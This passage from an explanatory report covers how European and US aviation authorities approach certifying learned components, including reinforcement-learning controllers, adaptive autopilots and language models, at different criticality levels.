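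Sharing matters more when each operator has little experience. Suppose a dangerous situation arises on average once in 300,000 flight hours, and ten operators each fly 100,000. Each operator has a 28% chance of encountering it, but there is a 96% chance that at least one will. If that operator tells the others, all ten can prepare.

Aerospace America suggests adapting aviation's existing arrangements to autonomous aircraft. Companies would describe events in common terms and put the data in a protected store with clear limits on its use. A neutral analyst would look for patterns and share the lessons with the companies. An AIAA working group plans to publish more concrete proposals in 2027.

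The main obstacle is that a company may lose more by reporting a failure than it gains from other companies' reports. A report could reveal how the company's system works, give evidence to someone suing it, or prompt an authority to restrict its aircraft. But companies also have a reason to cooperate, because one company's accident can delay approval for all of them. Protected reporting has to make reporting worthwhile for companies without hiding dangers from the authority.

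Machine learning also makes it harder for companies to learn from each other's failures. If a valve breaks on one aircraft, every operator with the same valve can inspect its own, but if one company's network mistakes a wet taxiway for a runway, another company's network may not make the same mistake. The most useful thing to share is therefore often the situation, as images or a simulation that other companies can use to test their own systems.

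## Which learned systems can be approved today, and which cannot?

As of December 2026, a learned component has the best chance of approval if it is frozen, was trained on labelled examples, advises a pilot, and needs no level stricter than DAL C. Neither EASA nor the FAA has a general binding rule for such components, so each agency settles the required evidence with each applicant. There is no accepted route to approval for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, adaptive models, language models bought from another company, or any learned component at DAL A or B.

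### Europe: levels, proposals and special conditions

EASA sorts AI systems by how much a person remains involved. It presented the levels below to Asian and Pacific authorities in September 2026. The examples are invented.

| Level | Role of the AI system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Sorting old engine data for an archive |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | Suggesting a cruise altitude |
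| 2 | Decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it | Rerouting around a storm while the pilot watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Choosing a diversion airport on an uncrewed aircraft |

An AI level depends on what the person does, so it doesn't measure danger. The DAL is based on the effects of a failure. A level 1 system that advises a pilot during landing could therefore need a stricter DAL than a level 3 system that flies a small drone over empty fields.

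EASA's documents also differ in legal force:

| Document | Standing | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Existing airworthiness rules | Binding | Every system on the aircraft |
| Special conditions | Binding on one project | Novel features that the existing rules do not address |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, November 2025 | Proposal | General specifications for levels 1 and 2 |
| Second NPA | Planned | Applying those specifications to each area of aviation |
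| Concept paper, Issue 2, March 2024 | Guidance | Machine learning at levels 1 and 2 |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 3, June 2026 | Draft guidance | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and level 3 |

NPA 2025-07 follows from the EU's AI Act, which covers AI in all industries. The Act sets requirements for high-risk AI, such as data governance, record-keeping and human oversight. These reach aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108, which changes the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules must take them into account. EASA wants the proposal to serve the areas of aviation named in Article 108 and to provide a framework that other areas can adopt later.

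The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). The specifications are too general to specify what a particular kind of aircraft or operator must do. The second proposal is meant to do that, and EASA's announcement, reprinted as Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, scheduled it for 2026. The regulations that EASA lists for amendment go well beyond aircraft design and include those on pilots' medical fitness, air traffic controllers' licences and aerodromes.

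Proposed Issue 3 goes furthest towards autonomy. It covers level 3 applications, which EASA says allow operations in which the human user is remote or absent. It also covers symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules. EASA observed in its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) that aviation's high safety standards were pushing some applicants towards such methods, in which engineers can trace the rules to requirements.

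In the meantime, EASA approves learned components through special conditions. It was already applying its concept papers to certification projects this way in 2023, so its guidance can bind a particular applicant even though it is not generally binding. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only components trained offline by supervised learning, and none that contain items at DAL A or B.

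### United States: existing law, new evidence

In its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA says it expects existing regulations to be adequate for frozen models, because they specify results instead of methods. A system must do its intended job, and its failures must not create an unacceptable hazard. But the FAA considers the existing guidance on software and complex hardware inadequate, because engineers cannot trace a network's weights to requirements. The FAA's *Technical Discipline*, which describes the work of its chief AI adviser, adds that assurance of such systems cannot rely on traditional design assurance.

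The applicant and the FAA agree on that evidence in an issue paper, a document that records how they will resolve an unusual certification question. If the regulations do not cover a novel feature, the FAA can add special conditions, as EASA does. This lets both sides tailor the evidence to a real product. However, the FAA acknowledges that manufacturers do not know beforehand which methods it will accept, and that this discourages them from bringing products to market.

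In 2024, the FAA planned to turn its experience into more general policy. It scheduled two draft policy documents for the end of that year and one or more "certification position papers" on specific uses of AI for early 2026, but gave no date for formal advisory circulars. The FAA's *Q1 2026 Small Airplane Issues List* (2026), dated 30 March, suggests that the position papers were late. It cites a position paper that applicants can follow for data-link radios, but none for AI software, which it calls an emerging issue. It tells applicants with AI software to coordinate with the FAA's policy division and warns that they may need an issue paper. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a government research report published in June on work that ended in 2024, also describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems.

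A bipartisan bill in Congress would require the FAA to publish a plan for improving issue papers (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026, *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification*). The bill is aimed at new kinds of aircraft, such as electric air taxis, and was still under consideration in August.

The FAA wants companies to start where failures do the least harm. For a small uncrewed aircraft, it suggests that DAL D may be appropriate even for a system that could cause loss of control. The same system on an airliner would need DAL A, because losing control would usually be catastrophic. Small drones could therefore carry learned controllers long before airliners do, even if the evidence about those controllers does not improve.

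The FAA is also still drafting its policy on runtime assurance for small aeroplanes, according to the March list, which describes the technique as new to that fleet. One question in the FAA's research plan is why a backup system that can guarantee safety should not fly the aircraft all the time. A simple backup that can only pull up cannot deliver passengers to their destination, but the question is harder to answer for a backup that can complete the flight.

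### Two authorities, one aircraft

EASA has tried to write general guidance before approving products, while the FAA has worked from individual products towards general guidance. EASA has used the term "human-AI teaming" for level 2, but the FAA objects to treating AI as a copilot or crew member because this obscures who is responsible. In its view, when automation takes over a pilot's task, responsibility moves to the system's designer.

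The difference may matter less in practice than it appears. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and wants evidence that the person can realistically perform their role when things go wrong. A manufacturer that relies on a pilot to catch a network's mistakes would have to show both authorities that the pilot can notice them in time.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier, fear that satisfying two different processes could make learned components uneconomic. The draft joint standard, which only goes up to DAL C, is meant to prevent this. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that the FAA and EASA also agreed in June 2026 to align their approval of new technologies and speed up the introduction of automated flight decks. Their leaders will review progress regularly, but the agreement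 does not create a common standard for learned components.

### Who may accept the risk

Armed forces generally approve their own aircraft and can accept risks that a civil authority would not. Under MIL-STD-882E, the US Defense Department's standard for system safety, an official formally accepts any remaining risk, and greater risks require more senior officials. Armed forces can therefore fly an immature system when they have a good reason, as the US Air Force did when it tested learned controllers on the X-62A with safety pilots aboard.

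An uncrewed satellite needs no airworthiness certificate, and if it fails, the only loss may be the mission. The operator can therefore try a neural network in orbit, as in the satellite test described earlier, without first showing that the network fails less than once in a billion hours.

Military and space operators can reasonably risk a drone or a satellite because they bear much of the loss themselves, but people on the ground or in other aircraft have not agreed to the risk. Military and space flights give a civil authority the evidence it lacks only to the extent that they produce useful data.

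### What has actually been approved

Some highly automated systems need no learned components, and some well-known learned components are still under review, so people can easily overstate what authorities have approved.

| System | Function and criticality | Learned component | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins Aerospace cruise-level function | Suggests altitudes to the pilot; DAL D | Small frozen network | FAA has approved the means of compliance |
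| PilotEye and Ailumina Vista | Detect other aircraft for the pilot; DAL C | Frozen network | Not certified as of October 2025 |
| ACAS X | Tells pilots how to avoid a collision | Table that a computer optimised | Accepted as a standard in 2018 |
| Garmin Autoland | Lands the aircraft in an emergency | None identified | Certified and in service |
| Auto GCAS | Pulls fighters away from the ground | None | In military service |

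The Collins function is the clearest success. Collins chose it as a test case because the pilot can ignore a bad suggestion. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain (ODD), the data and training process, and test results showing that the model met its requirements. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence can satisfy its rules. The FAA did not relax its requirements, even though the network is only a small part of a larger software product.

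The issue paper establishes which evidence the FAA will accept, but it is not approval to install a finished product. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not report that any airline is using the function.

Daedalean's PilotEye, for aeroplanes, and Ailumina Vista, for helicopters, are harder cases because they use cameras. Daedalean developed PilotEye with the avionics maker Avidyne. According to Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*, Avidyne applied for PilotEye's approval in December 2021. Daedalean reports that the FAA responded with an issue paper and EASA with its equivalent, a certification review item.

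The expected approval date then slipped. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that Daedalean expected approval by early 2025. By June 2025, the authorities had completed two of their four audits, and AIN (2025) gave the end of the year as the new target. In October, AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that no authority had yet certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation. It is unclear whether either product has been certified since. A system that only helps a pilot look for traffic went almost four years without a certificate, which shows how much work remained even at DAL C.

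Whether ACAS X counts as machine learning depends on the definition. The FAA says it does, because a computer derived its logic from weighted risks. But the result is a table of advice that stays the same in flight, and engineers can look up the advice for any situation. ACAS X is a strong precedent for approving behaviour that nobody wrote by hand, but not for approving a neural network, whose behaviour engineers cannot look up in this way.

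Garmin Autoland is no precedent for learned components either, unless Garmin shows that it contains one. Machine learning isn't needed to choose a runway by distance, length and weather, or to follow GPS guidance to it. The FAA's March list treats emergency autoland separately from AI software. According to the list, some regulations assume a pilot is flying, so the manufacturer must identify them and show that other features make the aircraft equally safe. Autoland is therefore better evidence that authorities can approve an aircraft acting without its pilot, at least in an emergency, than that they can approve a neural network.

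### Reinforcement learning: no right answers to check

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, usually in a simulator, with a reward instead of labelled examples. The reward is a formula that scores what the controller does. An applicant therefore has to justify the reward and the simulator instead of the labels and the data set, and there is no accepted way to justify either.

A sensible-looking reward can ask for the wrong thing. Suppose engineers train a route planner with one point for every minute saved and a penalty of 10,000 points for a crash. A shortcut through a mountain pass saves two minutes but adds a one-in-10,000 chance of crashing. Its average effect on the score is

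2 − 10,000 × 0.0001 = +1,

so training favours the shortcut. To make a two-minute saving not worth an added risk of one in a billion, engineers would have to raise the penalty to at least two billion points. But the simulator would then produce such a crash only about once in a billion attempts, so the planner would probably never encounter the penalty during training.

Simulator errors also do more harm when a planner learns in the simulator than when the simulator is used only for testing. If the simulated winds in a mountain pass are too gentle, the planner may learn to fly through the pass, and tests in the same simulator will wrongly show that the route is safe. Engineers need a separate simulator or real flights to discover the error.

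It is also harder to judge whether the training data are complete, because they depend on what the controller does. Once the controller learns to avoid the pass, it produces few new examples of flying there. If a storm later forces the aircraft into the pass, the controller may have little relevant training.

The FAA's emphasis on the finished model avoids only some of these problems. Precision, one of the six characteristics the agency wants applicants to measure, requires comparing the model's outputs with correct ones, and no expected outputs exist here. Engineers would have to set requirements for whole flights instead, such as a minimum distance from terrain.

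Once training ends, however, engineers can treat a frozen controller like any other network. They can test it, try to prove properties of the closed loop and add a monitor. If the monitor can prevent every dangerous outcome, gaps in the evidence about training matter much less.

### Adaptive models: the approved version disappears

The FAA calls frozen models "learned AI" and adaptive ones "learning AI". In its view, the manufacturer must assure each new version of a frozen model before use. The manufacturer cannot do this for an adaptive model, which may change even during a flight. The FAA concludes that the evidence for an adaptive model would have to cover the learning process itself, and that the agency may need new regulations, such as requirements for active monitoring or repeated certification.

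Suppose an autopilot estimates how strongly the aircraft responds to its elevator, the surface that controls pitch. The estimate starts at 1, which is correct, and every minute it moves a tenth of the way towards the latest measurement. A faulty sensor then reports 0.5 for ten minutes. The estimate falls to

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.67,

and the autopilot begins to move the elevator about one and a half times as far as it should. Tests that engineers ran with an estimate of 1 no longer describe this autopilot.

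This case is manageable because only one number changes. Engineers can keep the estimate between 0.8 and 1.2, limit how fast it moves, and verify the autopilot over that whole range as if the estimate were another input. Nobody can yet provide equivalent evidence for a network that adjusts 13,000 weights in flight. They would have to limit what the network can become and prove that every version within that limit is safe.

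In 2024, the FAA expected adaptive models to remain a research topic for more than three years, and gave them low priority. Its March 2026 list still describes adaptive autopilots as new to small aeroplanes, with policy in draft. For a manufacturer that wants to learn from experience, it is more practical to collect data in flight, retrain the model on the ground and seek approval for the new version.

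### Language models: somebody else did the training

A company that wants to put a large language model on an aircraft will probably buy or download one. It will have no control over the training, and often no access to the training data. For learning assurance, EASA asks for records of the data's sources, the checks on the labels and the independence of the test set. The company cannot supply these records if the developer keeps them secret or never made them.

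Missing records can make test results misleading. Suppose an applicant uses 1,000 published questions about flight procedures to test a model, and 400 of them were in its training data. The model answers all 400 correctly, along with 80% of the others. Its score is

(400 + 480) ÷ 1,000 = 88%,

although it gets only 80% of unfamiliar questions right. The applicant can avoid this by writing new questions and keeping them private.

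Fresh tests could replace some of the missing evidence, because the zero-failure bound applies regardless of who trained the model. The FAA has proposed that industry develop a standard for this kind of "black-box" validation, for uses where such testing is adequate, but has set no date. The method would suit a narrow, non-critical task, such as sorting pilots' questions by topic, better than open-ended conversation, where nobody can list the possible inputs or define every acceptable answer.

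The applicant must also be able to keep the model unchanged. If the supplier runs the model on its own computers and replaces it, the earlier tests may no longer apply. Downloading the weights solves this problem but does not reveal what was in the training data.

Language models are easier to use on the ground. According to EASA, a tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. The FAA holds companies responsible for their certification documents however they produce them. An engineer may therefore use a language model to draft a test plan and then check the draft. Ryan reports that one of the ten finalists in an EASA competition in September 2026 was an AI system that helps engineers with certification requirements. If the same kind of model steered an aircraft based on its interpretation of air traffic control instructions, nobody would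 have time to check its work as thoroughly.

### DAL A and B: too little evidence for the worst failures

The last category overlaps with the others, because even a small frozen network trained by supervised learning has no accepted general route to approval at DAL A or B. In 2024, the FAA thought that methods shared with other authorities might be possible for highly critical frozen models between 2027 and 2029, if research was well focused.

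No replacement for traceability and structural coverage is yet strong enough for such rare failures. Testing alone might just reach DAL B, but not DAL A. Reaching DAL B would take 30 million failure-free hours, or almost three and a half years for a thousand aircraft flying nonstop with the same version of the model.

A blanket limit is probably too strict for some networks. One use the FAA wants to study is a network that solves a known equation more quickly. If engineers can check every output against the equation, they could have better evidence for the network than they have for much ordinary software. Such networks are better candidates for the first approval above DAL C than networks that interpret camera images.

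A manufacturer might also avoid the limit through the aircraft's design. If a catastrophe would require two independent parts to fail, ARP4754B can allow engineers to develop one to DAL A and the other to DAL C. A network at DAL C with a conventional monitor at DAL A might fit this pattern. But Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA allows no reduction merely because a learned component is part of a larger system. The manufacturer would have to show that the monitor does not share the network's sensors or other weaknesses, and that it can catch every output that could cause a catastrophe.
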